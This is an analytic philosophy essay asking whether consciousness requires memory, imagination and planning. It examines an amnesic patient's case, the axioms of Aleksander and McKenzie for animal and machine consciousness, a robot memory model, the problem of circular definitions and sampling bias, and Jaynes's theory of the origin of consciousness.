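# Does consciousness require imagination, memory and planning?

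## The question and its terms

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether a being must be able to remember, imagine and plan to be conscious. Some hold that these capacities are part of what consciousness is, so anything without them has no experience. Others think that consciousness and these capacities tend to occur together in adult humans, but that a creature could lack all three and still feel pain. The answer affects whether people should believe that newborn babies, animals, patients with brain damage and, for some writers, machines are conscious. In *Consciousness defined*, McKenzie (2024) argues that consciousness requires perception, memory and imagination together, and proposes this list as a test for animals and artificial systems.

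In December 2007 a professional illustrator, whom researchers call LSJ, caught a viral infection of the brain. It destroyed almost all of her hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobes that people need to form new memories of facts and events. Her sister told TIME that she "lives in a narrow sliver of the present moment." Gregory, McCloskey and Landau (2014), in *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia*, report that she converses fluently and names pictured objects within the normal range, even when they are shown from an odd angle. She copied a complicated line figure almost perfectly, scoring 34 out of 36, but scored 0 when she tried to draw it from memory ten minutes later. In three interviews about her life before the illness, 90 minutes in all, she did not recall a single specific event. She was unsure whether she had ever been married, though she had been married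 for about ten years.

If someone shows LSJ a picture of a kettle and she says that it is a kettle, almost anyone who met her would say that she is conscious of it. For them to be wrong, consciousness would have to depend on the memory she has lost, and she would have to be talking cheerfully without experiencing anything. If they are right, consciousness could still require memory in one of two ways. The kind it requires may be one she still has. She keeps her vocabulary, and she can hold things in mind for a few seconds, though less well than most people. She can also learn. *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* (Valtonen, Gregory and colleagues, 2014) reports that her playing of new viola pieces improved with practice, although she had no idea that she had played them before. Alternatively, it may be enough that she once had the memory she now lacks. Her case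 therefore can't refute the claim that consciousness requires memory until someone specifies which memory, which consciousness and what sort of requirement they mean.

### Senses of "conscious"

Phenomenal consciousness is having experience at all. In the phrase that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made standard, there is something it is like to be in a conscious state or to be a conscious creature. There is something it is like to have a toothache or smell coffee, and presumably nothing it is like to be a kettle. A state is access conscious when its content is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. The philosopher Ned Block made this distinction in the 1990s, partly to criticize writers who drew conclusions about experience from facts about function.

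When LSJ names the kettle, she shows that what she sees is available to her for report, which is access consciousness. It is a further inference that there is also something it is like for her to see it, though people routinely make such inferences about each other without noticing. Access consciousness and felt experience may well have different requirements. Some brief memory seems almost unavoidable for access consciousness, because it is hard to see how anyone could report a content that vanished the instant it arrived. It is less obvious that feeling a flash of pain requires memory.

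We also need to distinguish conscious creatures from conscious states. A creature is phenomenally conscious when it is having any experience at all, as a person does when awake or dreaming but, on the usual view, not under deep anaesthesia. A state is conscious if it is one of those experiences, or one of the contents available for use. A conscious creature has many states that are not conscious at the moment, such as a belief about the capital of France while she is thinking about lunch. So what a creature needs in order to be conscious may not be needed for each of its conscious states. It may be that a creature needs some memory to be conscious, but that many of its individual experiences do not depend on memory.

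People also use the word "consciousness" for things other than experience. McKenzie defines it as the apparatus that enables a creature to make decisions. Whatever that apparatus requires might also be required for experience, but that would need an argument.

### Kinds of memory, imagination and planning

Of the three capacities, memory has the most varieties. In the broadest sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017), it includes all learning, meaning any change in an agent's behavioural tendencies that results from its experience. This covers skills, such as riding a bicycle, and priming, in which encountering one thing speeds up the response to a related one. For example, a person recognises the word "Toronto" faster after reading "CN Tower" than after reading "Colosseum". Neither skills nor priming require the learner to bring anything to mind.

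Episodic and semantic memory both involve bringing something to mind. Episodic memory is memory of particular events from one's own past, and semantic memory is memory of facts. A traveller remembers giving a talk in Budapest (episodic) and remembers that Budapest is the capital of Hungary (semantic). A memory about one's own life can also be semantic, as when someone knows that she went up the CN Tower as a child only because her parents told her so. LSJ still has a little of this kind of memory, since she could name her elementary school, but she cannot remember an event as something she lived through.

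The psychologist Endel Tulving used the term "autonoetic consciousness" for the awareness of oneself as existing in a remembered past or an expected future. The term can cause confusion because "consciousness" also has broader meanings. Autonoetic consciousness is obviously connected to episodic memory, but Tulving's definition doesn't rule out that a creature without autonoetic consciousness could still feel a toothache.

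Other kinds of memory last only seconds. Retention keeps the just-past moment within present experience for a second or so. A listener who reaches the end of the word "hippopotamus" still has its beginning with her in some way, or she would hear only a stray syllable. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James distinguished this "primary memory" from memory proper. A recollected object has left consciousness and returned, whereas an object of primary memory "never was lost". James thought the directly felt present could last several seconds, which brings retention close to working memory, the small store that keeps information active for seconds so that it can be used. A person uses working memory when she repeats a phone number to herself while looking for a pen.

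Some standard definitions of memory already refer to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes working memory as the active manipulation of a few items "in a conscious workspace". It also reports that declarative memory, which covers episodic and semantic memory, is usually defined as memory whose content a person could, at least in principle, bring to consciousness. These definitions make consciousness necessary for both working and declarative memory, but leave open whether a creature without those kinds of memory could be conscious.

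Imagination is representing something one is not currently perceiving. Often this means sensory imagery, such as picturing the kitchen at home or running through a tune in one's head. It can also mean supposition, as when a person supposes that the last train has gone and works out what follows without picturing anything. René Descartes illustrates the difference in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). He can both understand and picture a triangle. He understands a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides, just as easily, but he cannot picture its thousand sides. Any blurred shape that comes to mind would serve equally well for any other figure with a great many sides.

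Perceptual filling-in is a more doubtful case of imagination. Someone who looks at a dog behind a picket fence sees one dog and not a row of slices, so her visual system has added something that was not in the light reaching her eyes. If this counts as imagination, nearly all human vision involves it, and the claim that consciousness requires imagination becomes much easier to defend but less interesting.

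Planning is choosing among possible actions by representing their outcomes beforehand. The simplest form is goal-directed choice, as when a person reaches for the left-hand mug because it has coffee in it. Someone who drives towards the office on a Saturday out of habit is not planning, because they haven't compared any outcomes. The most demanding form is deliberate foresight, as when somebody saves for three years towards a house and works out in advance what she would do if she lost her job. A claim that consciousness requires planning could mean anything in this range, and many more creatures are capable of goal-directed choice than of deliberate foresight.

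The three capacities also overlap. James thought that the object of memory is "only an object imagined in the past", with belief attached to it. Prospective memory, which is remembering to do what one has planned (posting a letter on the way home, say), belongs to planning as much as to memory. Scientific American's *Astronomy Writer Confronts Mysteries of Inner Space* reports that Michael Lemonick, who wrote a book about LSJ, thinks her memory loss limits her ability to "time-travel" into the future as well as the past. So an argument that consciousness requires episodic memory may imply that it also requires imagination, and perhaps planning, while an argument that it requires retention probably implies neither.

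### What "necessary" can mean

The word "necessary" is no more precise than "memory". It varies along at least three axes.

One axis is the relation between the two things, which a campfire can illustrate. Burning is a constitutive condition of the fire, because it is part of what a fire is. Striking a match was a causal precondition, because this fire would not have started without it, although lightning can start a fire in a forest. Smoke is a correlate. It usually accompanies fire, so seeing it raises the probability that there is a fire, but a clean gas flame gives off almost none, so the absence of smoke does not prove that there is no fire. A correlate is not a requirement, but it belongs on the axis because people easily mistake one for the other, especially when the only cases they know well are all of one kind, such as adult humans.

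Having a capacity is also different from exercising it. A lifeguard has to be able to swim, but she does not have to be swimming. Someone watching a film may be conscious without planning anything, which is a good objection to the claim that consciousness requires active planning, but not to the claim that it requires the ability to plan.

The last axis is time. A brain might need memory to become conscious but not to stay conscious. Similarly, an adult who speaks fluent Portuguese had to be exposed to the language at some point, but she could go on speaking it for years without hearing another word. LSJ, who lived fifty-seven years before the infection, would easily meet a requirement for memory that applied only to becoming conscious.

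These axes are not completely independent. If memory is part of what consciousness is, one would expect to find it wherever there is consciousness, so "constitutive, but only during development" is an odd combination. It is not quite incoherent, since having the right history can be part of what a thing is, as with a genuine banknote, which has to have come from the right printer. Even so, there are five kinds of memory, two senses of "conscious", and four two-way distinctions (creatures or states, constitutive or causal, capacity or exercise, now or at some earlier time). Together they give 160 combinations, and somebody could express any of them with the sentence "memory is necessary for consciousness". Six of them follow.

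| What the sentence might mean | Kind of memory and of necessity | At first look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has an experience unless she is recalling a past event at that moment | Episodic; exercise; now | Plainly false: people watch tennis without reminiscing |
| Nobody has experience unless she is able to recall events from her past | Episodic; capacity; now | Disputed: LSJ looks like a counterexample |
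| Nobody feels anything unless she knows some facts about the world | Semantic; capacity; now | Hard to believe of a toothache |
| Every experience contains something of the moment just gone | Retention; exercise; constitutive | Plausible |
| Nobody can report or reason from a content unless she holds it for a moment | Working memory; exercise; access consciousness only | Plausible, and close to true by definition |
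| No brain becomes conscious without first having learned something | Learning; causal; once, during development | Open |

An argument about one row should not be used to draw conclusions about another. If someone argues that consciousness requires retention and then concludes that LSJ, or a newborn baby, has no experience, they have switched rows.

### Descartes and Richet

Two early statements appear to contradict each other. Descartes wrote in the Sixth Meditation that his power of imagining is "in no way necessary" to the essence of his mind, since he would remain the same without it. Charles Richet, a Nobel laureate in physiology, wrote in Ribot's *Revue philosophique de la France et de l'étranger* in 1886, "Without memory no conscious sensation, without memory no consciousness." *Never sacrifice anything to laboratory work* (Evrard, Gumpper and colleagues, 2021) describes Richet as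 a pioneer of scientific psychology.

Both could be right. Descartes was making a constitutive claim, and he used "imagination" to mean imagery, such as picturing a triangle, which he contrasted with understanding a chiliagon. He did not claim that a mind could do without supposition. He also thought he could conceive of himself as complete without the faculty of perceiving, so the self that survives the loss of imagery is a thinker but may not have sensations. The memory Richet had in mind seems to have been much briefer than reminiscence. James quotes him as holding that a conscious sensation needs a present lasting at least a few seconds, and that suffering for a hundredth of a second, with no reverberation or recall afterwards, is not suffering at all.

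James thought this went too far. He replied that Richet could properly claim only "Without memory no consciousness known outside of itself." James allowed that a momentary state nobody remembers might still determine, while it lasts, what a person does next, but it cannot become an object of later thought. If a pain left no trace, the person who had it could not later say that it had hurt, and her silence would not be evidence that she had felt no pain.

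## Two arguments that all three capacities are required

Igor Aleksander and Craig McKenzie each require memory, imagination and planning, along with several other things, whereas Richet's claim was about memory alone. In 2003 Aleksander, an engineer at Imperial College London, and his colleague Barry Dunmall published five "axioms" of being conscious. McKenzie, an immunologist at Monash University in Melbourne, offers a definition with six parts. Both want a list that applies to machines as well as animals. Aleksander arrived at his by examining his own experience, and McKenzie by imagining creatures that lack one of the parts.

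### Aleksander and Dunmall's axioms

Aleksander wanted machines with the competence that living things owe to being conscious, such as a robot that could explore Mars by itself. Aleksander, Mercedes Lahnstein and Rabinder Lee explain the origin of the axioms in the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005) of AISB, a British society for artificial intelligence research. Aleksander and Dunmall listed the sensations that were important to them in their own consciousness, then asked what mechanism had to exist to sustain each one. Aleksander states the five axioms in the first person in *Models Consciousness* (2004), and the table rewords them slightly.

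| Axiom | In the first person | Mechanism that Aleksander infers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | I am in the middle of a world that is out there | Cells that respond to a thing according to where it is, using signals from movements of the eyes, neck and body |
| Imagination | I can recall such worlds and imagine others | Feedback loops that keep the cells firing when the thing is gone |
| Attention | I am conscious only of what I attend to | Mechanisms that steer the eyes, or steer recall, towards one thing |
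| Planning | I imagine future events and act to get what I want | The same feedback loops, trained to run through sequences |
| Emotion | My emotions affect my decisions, and my decisions affect them | Circuits, some of them inborn, that evaluate imagined outcomes |

No axiom covers memory alone, because the second covers both recalling last summer's beach and imagining a beach on Mars. Planning then requires little more, because a network whose feedback loops can hold one state steady can also learn to move from that state to the next. Aleksander gives the example of wanting to pick up a pencil and seeing himself do it before he does it. A child learns the movement by trial and error. If brains work this way, a creature that can recall things can probably also imagine and plan. That would help explain why the three capacities so often occur together, but not why a creature needs any of them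 to see a pencil.

Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. When Aleksander examines his own consciousness, he finds the five features.
2. Each feature depends on a particular kind of mechanism.
3. Therefore any conscious organism must have all five kinds of mechanism.

The two premises may well be true, but they only show what an organism would need to have a consciousness like Aleksander's. His conclusion also requires the premise that nothing is conscious without all five features, which introspection can't establish. For example, a musician with perfect pitch might notice that every note of a melody comes to her with a name, but most people hear melodies without naming the notes.

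In *Conscious Machines?*, Aleksander extends the claim beyond himself to any organism, setting out what it must have "to be even minimally conscious", beginning with awareness of its presence in an external world. The wording of the axioms gives this claim little support. Only the axiom about attention is worded as a requirement, because it contains the word "only". In the others, Aleksander reports what he feels or can do. For example, "I can recall worlds" describes an ability, which doesn't imply that consciousness requires recall.

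Integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness, also starts from five introspective axioms, but the web page *axioms and postulates* presents them as properties of every experience. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne, “On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory”* reports the philosopher Tim Bayne's view that an axiom about consciousness must be both self-evident and essential. Planning does badly by that standard. A person who jumps at a clap of thunder hears it without planning anything, so experience does not require actual planning. It may require the capacity to plan, but that would not be self-evident, since nobody can tell by introspection that she would stop hearing thunder if she lost that capacity.

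Aleksander, Lahnstein and Lee say that by "axiom" they mean a starting point for designing a model, one that a person inwardly feels to be fundamental, rather than an axiom in the logician's sense. They also claim only that the five axioms are necessary, and invite other researchers to add more. Aleksander remarks that a sufficient set may be very large and "investigator dependent". But judgements about what is necessary come from the same introspection as judgements about what is sufficient, so it is hard to see why they wouldn't depend on the investigator too. His own lists have changed over the years. In 1996 he had one postulate and eleven corollaries. His article for the robotics website Robohub, *Machine consciousness* (2014), again lists five axioms, but replaces emotion with the capacity to decide what to do. That may only mean that the later list is incomplete, but introspection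 doesn't seem to compel anyone to accept this particular list.

The model that Aleksander, Lahnstein and Lee build from the axioms gives a further reason for doubt. They describe a diner reading a menu. A perceptual module takes in pizza, pasta and salad in turn, and a memory module recalls eating each one, including its taste and the feelings that went with it. An emotion module then gives pizza 3 for pleasure, pasta 2 for pleasure, and salad 1 for pleasure and 1 for lack of guilt. A small random network adds a number between 0 and 10, and the diner orders the dish she is thinking of if the total reaches 7. The random number has to be at least 4 for pizza, which happens 82.8% of the time, and at least 5 for pasta or salad, which happens 62.3% of the time.

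This is a clear account of how people make up their minds. However, the main tenet of the AISB paper is that people experience only what their brains "depict", meaning represent as out there in the world. In the model, only the perceptual and memory modules depict anything, and the dishes are scored by a separate emotion module. The tenet therefore gives no reason to think that a diner who could perceive the menu but not choose from it would have no experience of it.

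### McKenzie's definition

McKenzie's six requirements are perception, memory, imagination, a sense of self, desire and decision, and they form a chain. Suppose a woman smells gas in her kitchen. She remembers what the smell means and imagines the explosion. She knows that she herself would be in it, wants to avoid that, and decides to leave. McKenzie defines consciousness as the capacity to generate such desires and decisions by distinguishing self from non-self through perception, memory and imagination. Imagining possible futures and deciding among them is planning, although McKenzie doesn't list planning by name.

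Some of the parts are less demanding than they sound. Memory is any storage of perceived information. A sense of self is the ability to tell oneself from everything else, and does not require a life story. The creature does not have to act either, since dreamers make decisions while lying almost still. Imagination is more demanding, because it includes working out the consequences of an action and inventing things that have never existed.

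To show that each component is necessary, McKenzie borrows a method from biology. Biologists disable a single gene in mice and see what goes wrong. If they suspect that a gene is needed for hearing, for example, they can disable it and check whether the mice react to a noise. McKenzie imagines removing one component of consciousness at a time and asks whether the remaining creature would be conscious. Because there is no actual creature to examine, the answer has to come from prior beliefs about what consciousness is.

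**Perception.** McKenzie argues that a creature that never had perception would have nothing to store and no way of telling itself from its surroundings. This is plausible, and it suggests that perception is needed for consciousness to develop, at least in creatures like us. But it leaves open whether an adult who lost all her senses would lose consciousness too. McKenzie counts dreamers as conscious while they experience a world their own brains have made up, which suggests that such an adult would remain conscious.

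**Memory.** McKenzie describes a creature without memory that looks at a chair, imagines what it is and what it could be, forgets at once and starts again. It is "stuck imagining things over and over again", and McKenzie concludes that it is not conscious. But being stuck this way sounds like an experience, even if a tedious one, so the creature may still be conscious. It clearly can't go on to decide whether to sit down. McKenzie compares it to robots that the roboticist Rodney Brooks described, which move around without stored memories and which few people would call conscious. But those robots don't imagine anything, and imagining is what made the creature seem conscious. It is also unclear how the creature can imagine a chair's possible uses without memory, since elsewhere McKenzie makes memory the framework for imagination.

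**Imagination.** A creature with memory but no imagination can act on what it has learned, but it can't anticipate a situation that it has neither met nor been taught about. McKenzie says that this creature has no consciousness, then adds that "with the exclusion of physical pain" it may be unable to suffer mentally, because it can't imagine being better off. If it feels pain when it treads on a thorn, there is something it is like to be this creature, and it is phenomenally conscious without imagination. If "physical pain" means only the nervous system's reaction to damage, with nothing felt, then McKenzie had no reason to make an exception for it. Perhaps the phrase just sets pain aside as a separate subject, but the explanation is still odd, because a creature with no experience at all can't suffer, whether or not it can imagine being better off.

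**Sense of self.** McKenzie describes a creature without a self as permanently experiencing "ego death", the loss of any sense of self that some people report after taking psychedelic drugs. The creature can still learn and understand, but it fails the test because it cannot form desires or make decisions. Again, a creature experiencing ego death seems to be experiencing something.

McKenzie never removes desire or decision, but uses them as the standard for judging each case. Each creature fails because it could not make the right kind of choice. The test can therefore establish at most that deliberate choice needs perception, memory, imagination and a sense of self, which is a reasonable conclusion. Extending that conclusion to consciousness requires defining consciousness as the apparatus of deliberate choice, which is the definition the test was supposed to support.

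### Cases that might have counted against the list

McKenzie considers two real cases in which there seems to be experience without all of the components. One is the foetus. McKenzie counts adults in REM sleep, the stage associated with vivid dreams, as conscious, partly because certain brain rhythms in macaques look much the same during REM sleep as when the animals are awake. Researchers have observed REM sleep in foetuses too. McKenzie accepts that foetuses probably dream, and suggests they dream of the sounds and sensations of the womb. But they have little or no memory to give these dreams a context, so McKenzie concludes that they are probably not conscious, and describes such a dream as meaningless to "the yet-to-be-conscious mind that experiences it".

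Foetal REM sleep may involve no experience, and sleep stages alone would not show whether it does. But McKenzie argues that what foetuses experience means nothing to them in the long term, not that they feel nothing. The same is true of most adult dreams, which people forget soon after waking.

In the other case, some writers hold that people who meditate or hallucinate can lose all sense of self and yet keep a bare kind of attention. McKenzie replies that this state is unlikely to be conscious, because attention would be pointless to a mind without a self. Even if that is so, people can have experiences that serve no purpose. For example, a person lying awake can hear a dripping tap without having any use for the sound.

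In both cases, McKenzie denies consciousness because a component is missing, so neither case can be evidence about whether that component is necessary.

McKenzie says that the adaptive immune system can also be considered conscious under this definition, in a rudimentary way, though most people would exclude it. It detects foreign molecules, remembers them in long-lived cells, "imagines" new molecular shapes by shuffling and mutating its receptors, and distinguishes self from non-self. This process is nothing like picturing an explosion in the kitchen. McKenzie also holds that people under anaesthetic are not conscious, so a surgical patient would be unconscious while her immune system, still fighting off infection, was conscious. It seems more likely that the definition has picked out something other than experience than that this is a surprising discovery.

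### The case for an engineer's definition

The best defence of McKenzie is that the definition describes the machinery of conscious thought, not experience as such. McKenzie calls consciousness an apparatus and treats feelings as something the apparatus uses to make decisions, not as part of it. On this reading, the creature with the thorn in its foot may feel pain and still lack that machinery. This is an acceptable use of the word, since people often say "conscious" when they mean "deliberate", as in "a conscious effort". An account of what conscious efforts require would be useful, and it could sensibly include memory, imagination and some way of comparing outcomes.

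Engineers have a further reason to want such a list, because nobody can build a machine to the specification "there is something it is like to be it". Ron Chrisley, Rob Clowes and Steve Torrance describe an "engineering" approach in the opening paper of the AISB volume. Followers of this approach count themselves successful if they build a system that does the kinds of things that require consciousness when a human does them. In his slides, Aleksander quotes the computer pioneer Tom Kilburn's advice that at some point one has to stop talking and make something, even if it is a mistake.

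The axioms did help him to build VisAw, a program described in the Robohub article. It moves an artificial eye over pictures of faces and can reconstruct a whole face from a partial glimpse. He judges that it meets the first three axioms, but says it may be impossible to verify that it is conscious. He finds it useful for testing ideas about how the visual parts of the brain work. In *Axioms, properties and criteria*, Clowes and Seth recommend keeping to this kind of use, arguing that artificial consciousness is better pursued as a way of developing theories than as an axiom-driven project to build a conscious artefact.

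Critics object that engineering of this kind explains only how a system processes information, not why any of the processing feels like something. Aleksander (2007), in *Modeling Consciousness in Virtual Computational Machines*, reports the main reply, that we can discuss sensations as "virtual" states. These would be like the calculator on a computer screen, which adds and subtracts as a pocket calculator does but is physically quite different. This may show that experience need not depend on one particular material, but it doesn't help us decide which capacities a system needs in order to have experience.

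I think the engineer's reading saves the definition but removes most of its interest, because McKenzie wants to use it for more than engineering. McKenzie hopes to clarify when it is justified to kill a conscious creature, and whether conscious machines would have to suffer. Both questions depend heavily on whether a being that doesn't meet the definition can still be in pain, and on the engineer's reading it can.

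### A robot's memory

A third group, Balkenius, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2018), makes a related claim with a working model. *From Focused Thought to Reveries* describes a memory system for robots with three connected neural networks. One identifies objects, one records where they are, and one keeps recent items active as a working memory. After learning the letter L, the system can complete it from a fragment, a simple form of perceptual filling-in. It can also run without outside input. After learning the sequences X, Y, Z and P, Q, R, it replays either one from its first item. With more random noise, it sometimes jumps from one to the other and produces X, Y, Z, Q, R, which the researchers treat as a newly imagined episode. At a fork in a simulated maze, it replays both routes and finds that one leads to the goal, but it would need a separate mechanism to choose between them.

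This single system does a little remembering, imagining and planning. Balkenius and colleagues propose that a robot equipped with it, and with better senses and a way of selecting actions, could be conscious in a basic way, or could at least pass any behavioural test of consciousness. They think consciousness arises naturally once memory can fill in sensations and move from one state to another over time, so nobody would have to add it separately. They had run only computer simulations and had yet to test the system on a humanoid robot.

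Even if the robot turned out to be conscious, this would show that such a memory is enough for consciousness, given the other parts, and not that consciousness requires it. Similarly, a working diesel car doesn't show that all cars need diesel engines. The paper separately claims that consciousness requires an "inner world" of perceptions and imaginations, but it offers no argument for this. The claim also fits badly with the paper's own account of how minds evolved, in which even simple organisms have sensations such as itches and tastes, and these come before perception and imagination. An animal at that stage would have itches but no inner world. The authors could reply that an itch becomes conscious only when an inner world is there to receive it, but they call sensations the first level of consciousness.

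The researchers' criteria for an inner world would also exclude some humans. One criterion is a test in which an experimenter repeatedly hides a toy under box A and then, in full view, hides it under box B. Infants of seven to ten months typically keep looking under A. The model makes the same mistake when its working memory is turned down, but not when it is turned up. Taken strictly, the criteria imply that an eight-month-old who looks under the wrong box has no inner world, and therefore no consciousness. The researchers do not draw that conclusion, and a mistake in searching for a toy would be weak evidence for it.

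## How a definition can settle the answer in advance

Suppose a woman believes that all birds fly, and a friend objects that penguins don't. She answers that penguins can't be birds and adds them to her list of flightless animals that aren't birds, which already includes the ostrich and the kiwi. She thinks the length of the list supports her belief, but the list isn't evidence about birds, because she would refuse to count any flightless animal as a bird.

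People can make the same mistake about consciousness. Let C be some capacity, such as memory:

1. Being conscious consists, at least partly, in having C.
2. X lacks C.
3. Therefore X is not conscious.
4. X is one more case in which C and consciousness are both missing, which supports the claim that consciousness requires C.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 is the problem, because X could support the claim only if X might have turned out to be conscious without C, and step 1 ruled that out before anyone looked at X.

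### Four ways into the circle

Few people would accept this argument written out like that, but there are at least four ways to end up with it.

The most open way to settle the answer in advance is to stipulate a definition. A writer can announce that by "conscious" she will mean "able to remember, imagine and plan", just as a railway company can announce that by "child" it means anyone under sixteen. Facts about consciousness or childhood can't refute these definitions, which only state how a word will be used, but neither definition is a discovery. If the writer goes on to say that a creature without memory isn't conscious, she is only repeating that it lacks memory.

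A definition can also settle the answer if the meaning of "conscious" changes partway through the argument. Suppose a surgeon defines being conscious of something as being able to report it afterwards. Her patient has had a drug that blocks new memories and can't report his operation, so she concludes that he wasn't conscious of it and that it didn't hurt. Her definition supports the first conclusion but not the second, because he could have felt pain without remembering it. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, calls consciousness a "mongrel concept" because people use one word for several very different things. In *What Is Dennett’s Theory a Theory of?*, Block compares this to Aristotle's use of "velocity" for both average speed and speed at an instant. A driver who takes an hour to go 40 miles may still have reached 90 miles an hour on the way.

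A third way is to reclassify the counterexamples, as the woman with the penguins does, and as McKenzie does with dreaming foetuses and selfless meditators. Reclassifying is sometimes right. People used to count whales as fish, but zoologists reclassified them as mammals because they breathe air, suckle their young and have mammalian skeletons. Those are good reasons even for someone with no opinion about whether all fish have gills. Reclassifying is circular when the only reason for saying that X is not conscious is that X lacks C.

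### Fifty out of fifty

The remaining way is harder to notice because it doesn't require a definition of consciousness. Suppose an ornithologist wants to know whether all birds fly, so she stretches nets between the treetops and examines the birds she catches. All of them can fly. She hasn't defined or reclassified anything, but she would have got the same result even if there had been a hundred kiwis on the ground below.

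A test for consciousness can have the same fault. Suppose that 20% of conscious subjects have no memory, so memory is not necessary for consciousness. Researchers who don't know this show each subject a picture, ask about it ten minutes later, and count anyone who describes it correctly as conscious. They then check 50 of these subjects for memory and find that all 50 have it, because no one could pass the test without it.

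Nobody without memory could have described the picture, so the researchers were certain to get 50 out of 50 whether or not consciousness requires memory. The result is therefore not evidence for either answer.

Now suppose they use a better test, which detects 90% of conscious subjects with memory and 45% of those without, and never certifies anyone who isn't conscious. Perhaps they ask about the picture while it is still in view, and subjects without memory often lose track of the question. If 20% of conscious subjects lack memory, then out of 1,000 conscious subjects, 720 of the 800 with memory pass, and so do 90 of the 200 without it. So 720 of the 810 who pass, or 8/9, have memory, and the probability that 50 certified subjects all have memory is (8/9)⁵⁰, or about 0.003. If memory is necessary for consciousness, that probability is 1. Finding memory in all 50 would therefore favour the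 view that memory is necessary over the view that 20% of conscious subjects lack it, by about 360 to 1.

A test can therefore be useful without being fair, like this one, which misses conscious subjects without memory more than half the time. But it needs a reasonable chance of detecting them, and the result depends on how common such subjects are.

| Conscious subjects who lack memory | Share of them that the test detects | Probability of 50 out of 50 |
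| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | None | 1 |
| 20% | 4.5% | 0.54 |
| 20% | 45% | 0.003 |
| 2% | 45% | 0.60 |
| None | Does not apply | 1 |

The fourth row shows a problem even for researchers with a good test. Finding memory in fifty out of fifty conscious subjects is strong evidence against the view that one conscious subject in five lacks it, but weak evidence against the view that one in fifty does. A claim of necessity allows no exceptions, so favourable cases can make it more probable but can't establish it.

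In practice nobody knows percentages like the 45%. To estimate one, researchers would need subjects who lack memory but whom they have other reasons to think conscious. LSJ, the illustrator with amnesia, would be a candidate. She could draw nothing of the figure she had copied ten minutes earlier, so a delayed test would count her as never having been conscious of it, which is hard to believe. McKenzie also recognises that tests of memory and recognition are difficult to interpret in patients with disabilities or brain injuries.

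Introspection is a test with the same fault. A person who searches her memory for an experience she had but did not remember will never find one, whether she had thousands or none. In *Consciousness and the Voices of the Mind*, Jaynes imagines asking a flashlight to look around a dark room for light. It would find light wherever it turned. Jaynes meant this to explain why people overestimate how much of their mental life is conscious, but it explains equally well why a person who relies on memory to find her experiences might conclude that they all involve memory.

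### Jaynes, Block and Dennett

The Princeton psychologist Julian Jaynes argued in his 1976 book, *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind*, that humans became conscious only a little over 3,000 years ago, after they had built cities and invented writing.

Jaynes's definition of consciousness has three main parts. "Mind-space" is the imagined inner space in which people "see" solutions and push worries to "the back" of their minds. The "analog I" moves around in that space as the body moves around in the real one. "Narratization" means fitting events into a story, with a before and an after. A woman who wonders whether to move house might picture herself in the new kitchen, then on the longer journey to work, then missing her old neighbours. She is using all three parts, and she is also imagining and planning. Jaynes also connects consciousness with episodic memory,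 asking how people could know themselves without reminiscing about what they have done. He thinks people learned all this from metaphors, so consciousness could not have begun before language.

Jaynes gives an argument for his definition. He says that perception, learning and reasoning can all happen without consciousness, which leaves the inner storytelling as the thing to explain. Part of his evidence is a 1901 experiment in which Karl Marbe asked his professors at Würzburg to judge which of two similar weights was heavier. They were conscious of the weights and the task, but found nothing in their consciousness that corresponded to the judgement itself. This suggests that one step in a conscious episode was unconscious, but it doesn't show that someone with no conscious experience at all could have done the task.

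Jaynes argues that anyone who thinks perception requires consciousness must also attribute consciousness to single-celled organisms and to the white blood cells that sense and devour bacteria. He expected few people to defend that conclusion, although McKenzie later accepted something close to it. But someone can hold that a person who looks at an apple normally experiences it, without holding that everything that responds to a stimulus has experiences.

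Jaynes's main historical evidence is the *Iliad*. In what he takes to be its oldest parts, nobody introspects, reminisces or sits down to make a decision. When there is an important choice to make, a god speaks and the hero obeys. Jaynes thinks these gods were hallucinated voices, and that people of the time had "bicameral" minds, with one part that gave orders and another that followed them. He admits there are many exceptions, such as a long speech by Nestor in Book XI, and points out that later poets added to the text. This is a fair reply if scholars can date the exceptions from their language or style, but not if the only reason for calling a passage late is that its speaker seems reflective, because that dismisses a counterexample by assuming the theory is true.

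Even if Jaynes is right about the *Iliad*, he has shown only that its heroes did not tell themselves stories about their own lives. He seems to have concluded much more. He begins his lecture by asking how mere matter could produce the "rich inner experience" that accompanies people all day and in their dreams. The philosopher W. V. Quine once asked him what it was like to be a person before consciousness existed. According to Quine, as Block reports, Jaynes answered that such a person had no more experience than a piece of furniture. If this second-hand story is accurate, Jaynes defined consciousness in terms of storytelling and then drew a conclusion about all experience.

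In *Was Man Really Unconscious for Centuries?*, a review for the *Boston Globe*, Block (1977) says that by "consciousness" Jaynes usually seems to mean the ability to think, plan, want, hope, deceive and so on. Block points out that chimpanzees can do some of this. One joined two sticks to reach a banana, and others have filled their mouths with water, coaxed over a keeper they disliked and spat at him. He adds that even if a hallucinated voice told Odysseus to build a hollow horse and fill it with soldiers, Odysseus still planned the trick, because the voice was his own. Jaynes could answer that he meant a special way of planning, in mind-space, which neither Odysseus nor the chimpanzee used. But narrowing the definition makes his conclusion less relevant to whether Odysseus felt anything.

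Block also objects that Jaynes confuses how people thought with their theories about how they thought. The Greeks may have made decisions much as we do but credited the gods. Similarly, a man who says the spirit moved him to call his sister has still decided to call her. Block allows that a theory of the mind can change the mind a little, and suggests that Freud's ideas made people more introspective than their grandparents.

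The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended Jaynes in *Julian Jaynes's Software Archeology* (1986). He reports a later version of Block's criticism, that Jaynes had at most found the date when people acquired the *concept* of consciousness, and that people were conscious before then, just as there was gravity before Newton. Dennett replies that some things, such as baseball and money, can't exist before people have concepts of them. He thinks the same is true of right and wrong, because a lion that kills a wildebeest does nothing wrong. If consciousness is like this, people became conscious only when they acquired the concept of consciousness. Dennett recognizes that this works only if people can have concepts without being conscious, because otherwise nobody could have acquired a first concept. He thinks they can, and cites Jaynes's remark that a bee has a concept of a flower, though not a conscious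 one.

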